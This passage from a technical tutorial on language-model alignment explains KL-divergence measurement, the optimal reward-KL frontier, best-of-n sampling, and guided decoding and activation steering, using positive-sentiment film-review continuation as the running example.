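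Sampling settings can produce KL without any training. The change from 60% to 69% in the earlier temperature example gives a KL of 0.018 nats. Over 48 such tokens that comes to 0.88 nats, nearly all of the strictest target in the table above. Top-k can have a larger effect. If the 50 most likely tokens hold 90% of the probability at each step, a copy of the model restricted to those tokens has a KL of 0.105 nats per token from the unrestricted copy, or 5.1 nats over 48 tokens.

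A program can also make the opposite error and miss a real difference. If it samples at a low temperature but computes both models' probabilities at a temperature of 1, an untrained copy of the reference policy has a measured KL of exactly zero, even though its texts follow a different distribution. According to PyTorch's documentation, its KL estimate is unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the distribution whose probabilities the program uses. With other tokens, the estimate is still nonnegative, so the error is easy to miss. Ziegler and colleagues avoided the problem by building a temperature of 0.7 into the reference policy before training, so that both models shared it.

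When texts vary in length, the average log ratio per token can be calculated in two ways. Suppose a 10-token text has a log ratio of 4 nats and a 50-token text has one of 5. Dividing the total log ratio by the total number of tokens gives 9/60, or 0.15 nats per token. Averaging the two texts' per-token rates, 0.4 and 0.1, gives 0.25. Only the first figure gives the correct average of 4.5 nats per text when multiplied by the mean length of 30 tokens.

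The sum should also include the end-of-text token. Suppose an aligned model ends a review right after a sentence of praise with a probability of 60%, where the reference policy would do so with a probability of 2%. When the model stops there, the end-of-text token adds ln 30, or 3.4 nats, to the sum. Leaving it out makes the model look closer to the reference policy than it is. The sum should exclude padding tokens, which programs add after the end of a text to make all texts in a batch equally long.

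A KL estimate from too few prompts can be inaccurate even with many continuations per prompt, because some prompts require a much larger departure from the reference model than others. The standard deviations that Amini and colleagues report seem to describe repeated sampling on the same 512 prompts. If so, the log ratio of a single continuation has a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats for a given prompt. Suppose that the true KL also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 nats. For the same amount of text, the standard error of the average is then 0.18 nats with one continuation for each of 512 prompts and 0.52 nats with 32 continuations for each of 16 prompts. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator can't reduce the part of this error that comes from the choice of prompts.

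## The best attainable frontier and best-of-n sampling

A frontier plot can show that one method beats another, but not how much better either could have been. Measuring that gap requires the highest reward that any policy could reach at each KL. On this task, a researcher can estimate that curve without training a model, because the optimal tilted policy is the reference policy with its continuations reweighted, and sampling from the reference policy is easy.

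### Estimating the optimal curve

For one prompt, draw N continuations from the reference policy, score each one, and give continuation i the weight w_i = exp(r_i/β). The weighted average of the rewards estimates the reward of the optimal tilted policy at that β. The KL follows from the policy's formula. The log ratio of any continuation is r/β − log Z, so its average is the average reward divided by β, minus log Z. The plain average of the weights estimates Z:

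reward ≈ Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i

KL ≈ reward/β − log( Σ w_i / N )

If four continuations have log odds of −3, 0, 2 and 5, and β is 2, their weights are 0.22, 1, 2.72 and 12.18. The weighted average reward is 4.07, up from a plain average of 1. The KL is 4.07/2 − ln 4.03, or 0.64 nats.

A real estimate needs far more samples. Averaging the reward and the KL over all prompts at the same β gives one point on the frontier, and repeating this for other values of β gives the rest of the curve. The same samples can be reused for every β because only their weights change. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the reward and KL estimates both converge to the true values as N grows. In the paper's tests on summarising Reddit posts and responding safely to harmful prompts, the reward estimate usually stabilised with fewer than 1,000 samples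 per prompt, though it needed more when β was small.

The frontier is hard to estimate at small values of β, where KL is high. At 8 nats, a typical continuation from the optimal policy is about 3,000 times more likely under that policy than under the reference policy, so a few hundred samples from the reference policy will probably include none like it. The KL estimate also can't exceed ln N, where N is the number of samples per prompt. It reaches this limit when β is close to zero, because nearly all the weight then falls on the single best sample, and the reward estimate equals that sample's reward. The estimated curve therefore stops at 6.9 nats with 1,000 samples per prompt and at 9.2 with 10,000.

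The errors tend to make the estimated frontier too low. Choosing one of the N samples with probability proportional to its weight is a policy. Its average reward is the average of the reward estimate, and its true KL is at most the average of the KL estimate. No policy can be above the true frontier, so the estimated point can be above it only by chance in a particular set of samples. If a trained model appears to beat the estimated optimum at high KL, the estimate probably used too few samples.

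### How close PPO came in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues used this method in their mock sentiment task to estimate the optimal curve for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and plotted their PPO runs beside it. After 2 million training continuations, the number they used in their main experiments, PPO was well below the optimum, but longer training largely closed the gap.

PPO maximises the same objective that defines the optimal policy, so the gap after 2 million continuations came from incomplete training. Much of the difference between two methods on a frontier plot may therefore reflect how long each one trained. Without the optimal curve, the shorter PPO runs might have looked like the best the algorithm could do.

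The comparison covers only the lower part of the KL range. The PPO models' reward kept rising at higher KL, but estimating the optimum there would have required too many samples. At 10 nats, the KL target for the models in the human sentiment evaluation, the reweighting method would need well over 22,000 samples per prompt.

### How much KL positive sentiment requires

With a simplified reward, we can calculate, without experiments, how much KL divergence the task should need. Suppose that every continuation is either positive, with a reward of 1, or negative, with a reward of 0. If a share s of the reference policy's continuations is positive, keeping only those gives a KL divergence of ln(1/s) nats from the reference policy, as in the earlier example with hostile openings.

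A policy can also be positive only part of the time. For a positive share q, the lowest possible KL is

q · ln(q/s) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − s))

| Positive share after alignment | KL if half were positive before | KL if a tenth were positive before |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 2.22 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 2.30 |

Going past the last row gains nothing, because every continuation there is already positive, but published experiments often go much further. The PPO targets in the DPO paper ranged from 3 to 12 nats, and the DPO model in the comparison of KL estimators was at 6.76 nats. A divergence of 6.76 nats is enough to keep only the best continuation in about 860.

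There are three possible reasons for such a high KL. Some prompts may be so negative that favourable endings are very rare. The classifier may also score ecstatic reviews higher than favourable ones, so a model can still gain reward once all its reviews are positive. Training may also have changed the text in ways that do not affect the reward. Rare favourable endings can't explain 6.76 nats on ordinary short openings, because the reference policy writes favourable reviews fairly often. Much of that KL must have come from stronger praise or unrelated changes. A comparison of two methods at 6 nats is therefore weak evidence of which one is better at making a review positive.

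Pinsker's inequality gives a simple limit on the gain at low KL. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show that the average of a reward between 0 and R_max can rise by at most R_max · √(KL/2). When the reward is the classifier's probability, 0.1 nats can raise the average by at most 0.22. The two-valued example comes very close to this limit, since 0.1 nats is enough to raise the positive share from 50% to 72%.

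### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n needs no training. It only has to score n continuations per prompt and discard all but the best.

A short calculation gives its KL divergence. Suppose no two continuations have the same reward, and replace each reward with its percentile among the reference policy's continuations. The percentile u of a random continuation is then spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n independent percentiles has density n · u^(n−1). The log ratio between best-of-n and the reference policy is therefore ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Under best-of-n, ln u averages −1/n, so the KL is

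ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n sampling has a win rate of n/(n + 1) against one further sample from the reference policy, because each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to have the highest reward.

| n | KL from the formula (nats) | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that n/(n + 1) is likewise an upper bound on the win rate. With the two-valued reward, the formula can be far above the true KL. If half the reference continuations are positive, best-of-4 returns a positive one 15 times in 16, failing only when all four samples are negative. Its KL is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives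 0.64. At n = 128, the KL is 0.69 nats and the formula gives 3.86. The win rate at n = 4 is 71.9% instead of 80%, counting each tie as half a win.

The formula is accurate when different texts have different rewards and the n samples are unlikely to include the same text twice. Beirami and colleagues found it very inaccurate for questions such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model repeats the same few answers. Review continuations of several dozen tokens rarely repeat, and a classifier rarely gives two different texts the same score, so the formula should be close on this task. When it is wrong, it overstates the KL of best-of-n and makes the method look worse than it is.

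### Where best-of-n is exactly optimal

For a single prompt with a two-valued reward, best-of-n is on the optimal frontier. In the example with n = 4, it multiplies the probability of every positive continuation by 1.875 and that of every negative one by 0.125, if it breaks ties at random. The optimal tilted policy also applies one factor to all positive continuations and another to all negative ones. The two policies are identical at β = 0.37, where exp(1/β) equals 1.875/0.125, or 15.

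When prompts differ in difficulty, best-of-n is no longer exactly optimal. The optimal policy uses the same β for every prompt, so it always multiplies the odds of a positive continuation by the same factor. Best-of-4 multiplies those odds by 15 on a prompt where half the continuations are positive, but by only 4.7 on one where a tenth are. The table gives calculated results for a dataset split evenly between these two prompts.

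| | Reference policy | Best-of-4 | Optimal policy at the same average KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive share, easy prompt | 50% | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Positive share, hard prompt | 10% | 34.4% | 43.0% |
| Average positive share | 30% | 64.1% | 65.1% |
| KL, easy prompt (nats) | 0 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| KL, hard prompt (nats) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Average KL (nats) | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Best-of-4 uses too much of its KL on the easy prompt, where most of the possible gain has already been made. The optimal policy moves some of that KL to the hard prompt and gains one percentage point overall. At n = 16, the difference falls to 0.3 points. Drawing more samples for hard prompts than for easy ones would bring best-of-n closer to the optimum.

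Scores that are nearly tied cause a larger loss. Suppose half the continuations have probabilities just below 1 and half just above 0, with no two exactly equal. Best-of-16 still nearly always returns a positive continuation, but it also picks the one with the highest score, even if the choice is between 0.9997 and 0.9998. This raises the KL from 0.69 to 1.84 nats and adds almost nothing to the reward.

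### Why best-of-n is usually close to optimal

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, compared the win rate of best-of-n with the highest achievable at the same KL. The win rate depends only on a continuation's percentile u, so the best policy for a given KL is the tilted policy with u as its reward. This policy reweights continuations by exp(c · u) for some constant c, while best-of-n reweights them by n · u^(n−1). Both give the most weight to continuations in the top percentiles. Assuming that rewards are continuous, they found that the two win rates differ by less than one percentage point at equal KL. The difference is largest at n = 2, where the optimal policy wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-n wins 66.7%. At n = 4, they win 80.4% and 80%, respectively.

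This result doesn't carry over to average reward, which depends on the distances between scores, not only their order. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, find that when rewards are distinct, best-of-n and the optimal tilted policy are the same if and only if the gap between a continuation's reward and the maximum follows an exponential distribution. This would hold, for instance, if the classifier's probabilities p were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the reward were log p.

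The table below compares best-of-n with the optimum for three possible distributions of the reference policy's rewards. The first row gives the KL of best-of-n when there are no exact ties, and the other rows give the lowest KL at which any policy could reach the same average reward under each distribution.

| | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| KL of best-of-n (nats) | 0.64 | 1.84 |
| Lowest KL, exponential shortfall | 0.64 | 1.84 |
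| Lowest KL, normal distribution | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| Lowest KL, half near 0 and half near 1 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

The last row probably most resembles IMDB continuation with the classifier's probability as the reward, because sentiment classifiers tend to give clearly worded reviews probabilities near 0 or 1. Best-of-n may therefore be further from the optimum with this reward than results from other tasks suggest.

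According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), best-of-n is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, among methods that only sample from the reference policy and score the results. The paper contrasts this with earlier work that found best-of-n suboptimal for expected reward. The distinction between win rate and expected reward disappears when the reward takes only two values, because win rate then increases linearly with average reward.

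*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) compares best-of-n with the optimal policy for long texts. It assumes that the model picks every token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of scores for single tokens. If n grows exponentially with the length m, as n = exp(mδ), the KL of best-of-n is at most δ nats per token. As m grows, the average reward per token under best-of-n approaches that of the optimal policy.

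Their proof then uses a result that applies to any alignment method. Suppose a policy's KL divergence from the reference model is no greater than that of the optimal policy at some β, and its reward is lower by at most ε. Then its KL divergence from the optimal policy is at most ε/β. For example, if β = 2 and the policy's log odds are at most 0.1 below the optimal policy's, its divergence from the optimal policy is at most 0.05 nats. Any method that reaches the frontier must therefore produce nearly the same distribution of texts as the optimal policy.

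These assumptions don't hold for real language. A model that picked tokens independently could not write a sentence, and the sentiment of "not good" isn't the sum of the sentiments of its words. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relax both assumptions and show that the result still holds when each token may depend on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward is a sum over neighbouring contexts. But both papers prove only that the divergence per token goes to zero, so the divergence over the whole text could keep growing. Neither proof guarantees anything for 48 tokens and n = 16.

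Experiments give better support for the practical claim. On IMDB continuation, Amini and colleagues found that best-of-n had the best trade-off among the methods they compared, for both win rate and average reward. The models they trained to imitate it came closest.

### The limit on reward gain

The optimal policy's gain in reward has an exact formula, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive in a few lines. Averaging the log ratio r/β − log Z over the optimal policy's texts gives KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref). Averaging it over the reference policy's texts gives −KL(π_ref ‖ π_opt). Subtracting the second average from the first removes log Z and leaves

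reward gain = β · [ KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_opt) ]

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. In the earlier example with the continuations "good!!" and "bad!!", the optimal policy at β = 5 had a KL of 0.32 nats, and the KL in the other direction is 0.43 nats. Five times their sum is 3.75, which matches the rise in average log odds from −0.10 to 3.65.

Earlier researchers had observed that reward rises roughly with the square root of KL, and the paper presents its formula as a correction to this rule. The two agree when the reference policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In that case, both directions of KL are equal and the gain is exactly σ · √(2 · KL). The square-root rule fails for other distributions, particularly when the policy has nearly reached the maximum reward.

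Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared the estimated limit with real methods on their summarisation and safety tasks. They computed the estimate from 10,000 samples per prompt and ran best-of-n with n up to 10,000. Best-of-n was on or near the limit at every KL value. PPO and GRPO were far below it, even though the researchers searched widely for good settings and reported each method's best run.

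Best-of-n and the estimated limit agree at the highest KL partly because of how the limit is estimated. With 10,000 samples and a very small β, the estimate is the reward of the best of 10,000 samples, which is also what best-of-10,000 achieves. The true limit there could be higher. The agreement at a KL of a few nats is better evidence, because 10,000 samples are enough for an accurate estimate in that range. This problem doesn't explain the poor results for PPO and GRPO, since an estimate that is too low would make them look closer to the limit than they are.

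### Smoothed best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n continuations and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. The estimate of the frontier uses the same weighting. A very small β gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives the reference policy. As n grows with β fixed, soft best-of-n approaches the optimal tilted policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the remaining distance for any finite n.

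In the two-valued example, with half the continuations positive and β = 0.37, the optimal policy is positive 93.75% of the time. Soft best-of-n converges to this rate as n grows, from 86.7% at n = 4 to 93.6% at n = 100.

Smoothing also avoids increasing KL just to choose between samples with almost equal scores. Suppose half the samples have a positive-sentiment probability just below 1, the other half have one just above 0, and β is 0.05. Any positive sample is then nearly 500 million times more likely to be picked than any negative one, but a sample at 0.9998 is only 0.2% more likely to be picked than one at 0.9997. Soft best-of-16 returns a positive sample almost every time with a KL of about 0.69 nats, compared with 1.84 for ordinary best-of-16.

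Aminian and colleagues bound the KL of soft best-of-n for a reward between 0 and R_max. In their notation β is the inverse of the one used here, and after conversion the bound is

ln( n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−R_max/β)) )

It is zero when β is very large and rises to ln n as β approaches zero. The same paper finds that smoothing can help when the reward model predicts true quality poorly.

### The cost of n samples

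Best-of-n generates n continuations for every one it returns. Amini and colleagues note that, even with parallel sampling, this divides the number of texts a given machine can produce by n. The classifier also has to score every sample.

The extra sampling matters little in an experiment. Evaluating best-of-128 on 512 prompts takes 65,536 continuations, far fewer than the 2 million in one of the 2019 PPO runs. The same samples can also be reused for every smaller n. For example, we can estimate the average reward of best-of-2 from five scored samples by weighting them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, from highest to lowest reward. Each weight is the chance that a random pair includes that sample as the better of the two.

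In regular use, best-of-n generates n continuations for every answer, while the PPO model generates only one. After about 16,000 answers, best-of-128 has generated as many continuations as that PPO run did in training. At high KL, n becomes very large, because each additional nat multiplies it by about 2.7. Matching a KL of 8 nats takes n ≈ 8,100, and 10 nats takes about 60,000.

Beirami and colleagues analyse rewind-and-repeat, which saves samples by drawing continuations one at a time and stopping when one reaches a chosen reward. With a two-valued reward, it takes two draws on average when half the continuations are positive and ten when a tenth are, and the result is always positive. Its KL divergence is ln(1/s), where s is the share of reference continuations that reach the threshold.

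The number of draws alone gives an unbiased estimate of this KL. If the first acceptable continuation is draw number M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if M = 1. A continuation accepted on the third draw counts as 1.5 nats. Rewind-and-repeat gets more reward than best-of-n from the same computation, but in the researchers' examples it had a lower win rate at equal KL.

Both procedures score a continuation only when it is complete, so they use as much computation on a review that has turned negative by its tenth token as on the one they return. Choosing among short blocks of text during generation avoids some of this waste. Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise best-of-n generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL with about a tenth of the samples.

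## Guided decoding

Guided decoding scores a continuation while the model is still generating it and uses the score to choose what comes next. The score comes from a second model, which is often much smaller, and the base model's weights stay the same.

### The ideal next token

The optimal tilted policy gives probabilities for whole texts. To get its next-token probabilities, take a prefix y_≤t (the tokens up to and including position t) and add up the policy's probabilities for all texts that start with it. The sum is π_ref(y_≤t | x) · G(y_≤t) / Z(x), where

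G(y_≤t) = E[ exp(r(x, y)/β) ], with the rest of y sampled from π_ref

Dividing this sum by the one for the prefix that is one token shorter cancels Z(x) and leaves

π_opt(y_t | x, y_<t) = π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) · G(y_≤t) / G(y_<t)

The ideal probability of a token is its reference probability times a factor that depends on the rewards that could follow it. G(y_<t) is the same for every candidate token, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. In *PITA*, Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) prove the same rule by working backwards from the last token. They write it in terms of β · ln G, which they call the soft value.

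With an exact G, a program could sample from the optimal policy without training the base model or discarding any drafts. But estimating G by brute force is far too slow. Finishing the text 100 times for each of the 10 most likely tokens at each of 48 positions would take 48,000 partial continuations per review.

### Scoring an unfinished review

The sentiment classifier estimates whether a text is favourable as it stands, while guidance requires a prediction of how the finished text will score, so the classifier is not a direct substitute for G. For example, a classifier trained on whole reviews would probably give the opening "I expected to hate this film" a low score because of the word "hate", although a reviewer who starts this way may well go on to praise the film. The classifier's training data also contains few fragments, so its scores for them are unreliable in general.

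The usual solution is to train a value function, a model that reads an unfinished text and predicts the final reward. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, compare two ways to do this. The first follows FUDGE, a method from 2021. The researcher samples continuations from the reference policy, scores each finished text, and trains the value function to predict that score from every prefix of the text. The training loss is the squared error. If a prefix leads to a score of +4 three times and −4 once, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, +2. With enough samples, the value function therefore learns the expected reward

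V(y_≤t) = E[ r(x, y) ], with the rest of y sampled from π_ref

The second method, CD-Q, uses the final score as the training target only at the end-of-text token. For any earlier prefix, the target is the average of the value function's own predictions after one more token, weighted by the reference policy's next-token probabilities. CD-Q can learn from texts from any source, while FUDGE needs texts from the reference policy to learn the right averages. But CD-Q needs access to the reference policy during training, and errors in its predictions feed back into its targets.

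V is still not the quantity in the ideal rule, because it averages the reward itself and G averages exp(r/β). Mudgal and colleagues arrive at V by choosing a different objective. At each step, their policy maximises

λ · (expected gain in V from the next token) − KL of the next-token distribution

where λ sets the strength of the guidance, much like 1/β. The solution multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(λV). This objective treats every step as if the unguided reference policy would write the rest of the text, although guidance will continue at every later step.

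### One step with three tokens

Suppose a review has reached "The plot was", and the next token can be "gripping", "thin" or "dull". Finished reviews have log odds of +4 if they are favourable and −4 if they are not. Setting β to 2 makes λ 0.5. The table compares the two rules.

| Next token | Reference probability | Favourable endings | G | Probability using G | V | Probability using V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
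| gripping | 30% | 90% | 6.66 | 49% | 3.2 | 73% |
| thin | 50% | 50% | 3.76 | 46% | 0 | 25% |
| dull | 20% | 10% | 0.86 | 4% | −3.2 | 2% |

Both rules favour "gripping" and nearly eliminate "dull", but they treat "thin" very differently. Half of the reviews that continue with "thin" end up favourable, and later guidance can steer towards those. G gives the token credit for this, while V weights the good and bad endings equally, so its value is zero.

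The difference affects the reward-KL frontier. If one more token determines whether the review is favourable, guidance with V produces favourable reviews 99.1% of the time at a total KL of 0.69 nats, while the optimal policy could reach the same share at 0.57 nats.

However, V has the practical advantage that it doesn't depend on β. A researcher can train one value function and trace a whole frontier by changing λ at decoding time, which is how Mudgal and colleagues draw their curves. G changes with β, and at small β a few very high rewards dominate it, making G hard to learn. Q#, which Bobbili and colleagues use as a baseline, avoids this trade-off by learning the distribution of final rewards after each prefix and calculating G from it.

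### Tokens, blocks and beams

A value function can guide generation in several ways. Token-wise sampling adjusts the next-token probabilities at every position, as in the example. Mudgal and colleagues do this by running the value function once per generated token. If the value function has to read each candidate prefix separately, scoring the whole vocabulary takes a lot of compute, so some methods adjust only the most likely tokens.

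Blockwise best-of-K samples K short blocks from the reference policy, keeps the one whose prefix has the highest value, and repeats from there. A reader can see the first block as soon as the program has chosen it, while ordinary best-of-n shows nothing until all n texts are complete. Chunk-level beam search keeps W partial texts, extends each with K different chunks, scores all W · K results and keeps the best W.

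The table shows the cost of one 60-token review with blocks of five tokens.

| Method | Tokens generated | Scores computed | KL of the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-wise sampling | 60 | 60 passes, each covering all candidates | measurable from log ratios |
| Best-of-16 | 960 | 16 | about 1.84 nats |
| Blockwise best-of-4 | 240 | 48 | at most 7.6 nats |
| Beam search, W = 4 and K = 4 | 960 | 192 | no simple formula |

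KL is easy to measure for token-wise sampling because the program computes the adjusted probability of every token before it samples one. The plain and Rao–Blackwellized estimators both work unchanged.

In blockwise selection, the program can compute a block's probability under the reference policy but not its probability of being chosen over K − 1 other random samples. Mudgal and colleagues therefore use an upper bound on the KL divergence, which is the best-of-n formula multiplied by the number of blocks. For K = 4 and 12 blocks, the bound is 12 × 0.64, or about 7.6 nats. It can be far too high when blocks are short, because the samples will often include duplicates. Estimating the true KL would mean ranking each chosen block among many more samples from the reference policy, which removes much of the saving in computation.

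KL divergence is even harder to determine for beam search, because the candidates share earlier text and compete across several partial reviews. They are not independent samples, so the blockwise bound doesn't apply. A frontier plot that compares token-wise and blockwise guidance uses an estimate of KL for the former and an upper bound for the latter, so the blockwise curve may appear too far to the right.

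### CriticControl

Mudgal and colleagues illustrate their method with sentiment but test it on dialogue and summarisation. *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports an early result for film reviews. Its method, CriticControl, trains a value function to predict the classifier's positive probability for the finished review. At each step, it multiplies a token's reference probability by the ratio of the prediction after that token to the prediction before it.

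This ratio matches the ideal rule when the reward is the logarithm of the positive probability p and β is 1, because exp(r/β) is then p and G is the expected positive probability. A perfect CriticControl would therefore sample from the optimal tilted policy for that reward. The actual system differs in that it trains its value function on texts sampled at a temperature above 1, to make the examples more varied, and adjusts only the 10 most likely tokens.

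The base model was GPT-2-medium, with 345 million parameters, fine-tuned on IMDB reviews. The prompts were the first eight tokens of reviews, with 2,500 prompts in the test set. The comparison included two other guidance methods. PPLM changes the model's internal activations at each step by following the gradient of a classifier. GeDi compares the probabilities that a positive and a negative language model assign to each token. CC-LM is GeDi's positive model alone. Kim and colleagues also trained GPT-2-medium with PPO on the same reward.

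| Method | Classified as positive | Perplexity | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 57% | 11.9 | 0.78 |
| PPLM | 60% | 142.1 | 0.73 |
| CC-LM | 76% | 15.8 | 0.72 |
| GeDi | 84% | 38.9 | 0.76 |
| CriticControl | 90% | 13.0 | 0.87 |
| PPO | 94% | 13.4 | 0.84 |
| PPO with CriticControl | 99% | 13.4 | 0.80 |

CriticControl produced the highest share of positive reviews among the methods that left GPT-2-medium frozen, and it barely increased perplexity. PPO produced a slightly higher share, and adding guidance to the PPO model raised its share to 99% but lowered its grammar score. PPLM raised the share of positive reviews by only three percentage points and increased perplexity 12-fold.

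Human readers saw a much smaller effect than the classifier did. Kim and colleagues showed annotators 200 pairs of continuations and took the majority vote of three. The annotators found CriticControl more positive than plain GPT-2 in 41% of pairs, less positive in 36%, and equal in the rest. CriticControl would have led by 33 points if they had agreed with the classifier on pairs that it puts in different classes and split evenly on the others. Its actual lead of 5 points could be due to chance in a sample of 200 pairs. CriticControl and GeDi tied on sentiment at 35% each. On fluency, the annotators preferred CriticControl to GeDi by 42% to 32%, but preferred plain GPT-2 to CriticControl by 44% to 38%.

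These results can't go on a frontier plot because Kim and colleagues report perplexity, not KL. Raising the positive share from 57% to 90% requires a KL of at least 0.27 nats, but the true figure could be many times higher. Perplexity is a poor substitute for KL because a model that wrote the same fluent, positive review of every film would have low perplexity and a very large KL.

### Integrated Value Guidance

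A small model can also guide a larger one. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used value functions based on the smallest GPT-2 to steer the medium, large and XL (1.5 billion parameters) versions. The reward was the log odds from a DistilBERT classifier trained on IMDB, and the test set had 1,000 prompts.

Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of value function. The explicit kind is a model trained in the FUDGE manner to predict the final reward. The implicit kind comes from a pair of small language models, one before and one after DPO training. Its value for a prefix is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities:

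implicit value = log π_DPO(y_≤t | x) − log π_ref(y_≤t | x)

This works because the derivation of the ideal rule shows that the probability ratio would equal G(y_≤t)/Z(x) if DPO training found the optimal tilted policy exactly. To sample token by token, the program raises the small models' ratio to a power that sets the guidance strength, then multiplies the large model's next-token probabilities by the result. The large and small models need the same vocabulary, so the experiment used only GPT-2 models.

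In token-wise sampling on film reviews, implicit values raised the reward considerably, while explicit values had little effect. In chunk-level beam search, explicit values helped much more than implicit ones. Integrated Value Guidance uses both, sampling tokens with implicit guidance and then ranking five-token chunks by their explicit value, with W = 4 and K = 4. It achieved the highest reward of the methods tested, including best-of-16.

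Liu and colleagues suggest that sentiment often depends on single words, such as "like" in place of "dislike", but acknowledge that they have no theory for the difference. The three-token example offers one possible reason, since implicit values approximate G and explicit ones approximate V. Noise may also contribute, because a single token usually changes the expected reward by much less than the reward varies between possible endings, which makes the token's effect hard for an explicit value function to learn. Five tokens change the expected reward more, and beam search only needs to rank the candidates correctly.

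The advantage over best-of-16 is less certain. Liu and colleagues ran Integrated Value Guidance at four strengths and reported the best result, whereas best-of-16 has no such setting to tune. They plot reward without KL, so the strongest guidance could score higher simply by moving furthest from the base model. Implicit guidance also runs two extra models for every token, while the explicit value function runs only at the end of a chunk. In a timing test with a 70-billion-parameter chat model, chunk-level search added little time, but token-wise implicit guidance added much more. The researchers conclude that chunk-level search alone may be the better choice in practice.

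### PITA and Q#

Only one of these three film-review experiments, by Bobbili and colleagues, reports KL. Their method, PITA, learns from comparisons between texts instead of reward values. During training, the program stops at a random point in a text and finishes it once by always taking the most likely token, then several more times by random sampling. A judge marks which sampled endings beat the first ending. The value function learns the probability that a sampled ending wins, and the log odds of that probability replace the reward. Because the program averages over endings before converting to log odds, it only approximates G.

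The sentiment test used 5,000 IMDB prompts of 60 tokens each, with continuations of up to 60 tokens. The base model was TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model. The reward was the classifier's raw positive-label score for the prompt and continuation together, typically between −3 and +3. Q# learned from the true reward. Q#-HF first trained a reward model on comparisons and then ran Q# on it.

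| Method | Average reward | Gain | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | −0.52 | | |
| Q# | 0.22 | 0.74 | 7.51 |
| Q#-HF | −0.44 | 0.08 | 5.22 |
| PITA | 0.01 | 0.53 | 7.27 |

Bobbili and colleagues call the KL "token-level" but don't say whether they sum or average over tokens. An average of 7 nats would make a typical token over 1,000 times as probable under the guided policy as under TinyLlama. The continuation they print is ordinary English, so the figures are more likely to be sums over the whole text.

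The comparison between Q# and PITA is limited because each method has only one data point, but Q# is probably more efficient. If PITA's reward gains diminish as KL rises, as gains do on the optimal frontier, PITA would have gained at most 0.55 at 7.51 nats. Q#-HF moved 5.22 nats from the base model and gained almost no reward, which the researchers attribute to a poorly learned reward model.

All three methods also seem to be far below the best attainable frontier. By the best-of-n formula, 7.5 nats is enough to pick the best of about 5,000 continuations, and it would be surprising if that one scored only 0.74 above the average on a scale with a range of about 6. The long prompts, which make up about half of the scored text, may explain part of the shortfall. The printed example begins with a complaint that the writing, direction and nearly all the acting are off the mark, but PITA's continuation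 calls the acting excellent.

### Steering internal activations

Guidance can also act inside the model. A transformer such as GPT-2 has many attention heads, components that pass information between positions in the text. Each head adds a list of numbers, its activations, to a shared internal state from which the model computes next-token probabilities. Steering changes these activations without changing the model's weights.

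In their hidden-state method, Zhang and colleagues first looked for heads that affect sentiment by switching off one head of GPT-2-large at a time, generating continuations for 300 prompts and measuring the change in the classifier's score. Of the 160 heads they scanned, 52 clearly raised sentiment on average and none clearly lowered it. They chose four of the heads with the strongest positive effects and trained one vector for each, using pairs of better and worse reviews and a loss similar to DPO's. During generation, the program multiplies each vector by a strength and adds it to its head's activations. Each head has 64 activations, so the intervention has only 256 trained numbers.

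The steered model still produces a probability for every token, so its KL is as easy to measure as that of token-wise guidance. It also needs no second model during generation. The reward was the classifier's probability of positive sentiment minus its probability of negative sentiment. On 2,048 test prompts, steering matched the DPO model's reward at an interpolated KL of 0.0166 nats per token, compared with 0.0183 for DPO, which would be 1.0 and 1.1 nats over 60 tokens. Two other methods that train interventions on activations, BiPO and LoReFT, didn't reach DPO's reward at any strength tested.

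This is a small advantage over a single DPO model, which the researchers downloaded rather than trained. They did not match the training data or the computation. A DPO model with a different β, or from an earlier point in training, might have reached the same reward with less KL. The experiment still shows that a tiny intervention can match DPO's reward at a similar KL on this task.

### How guidance fails

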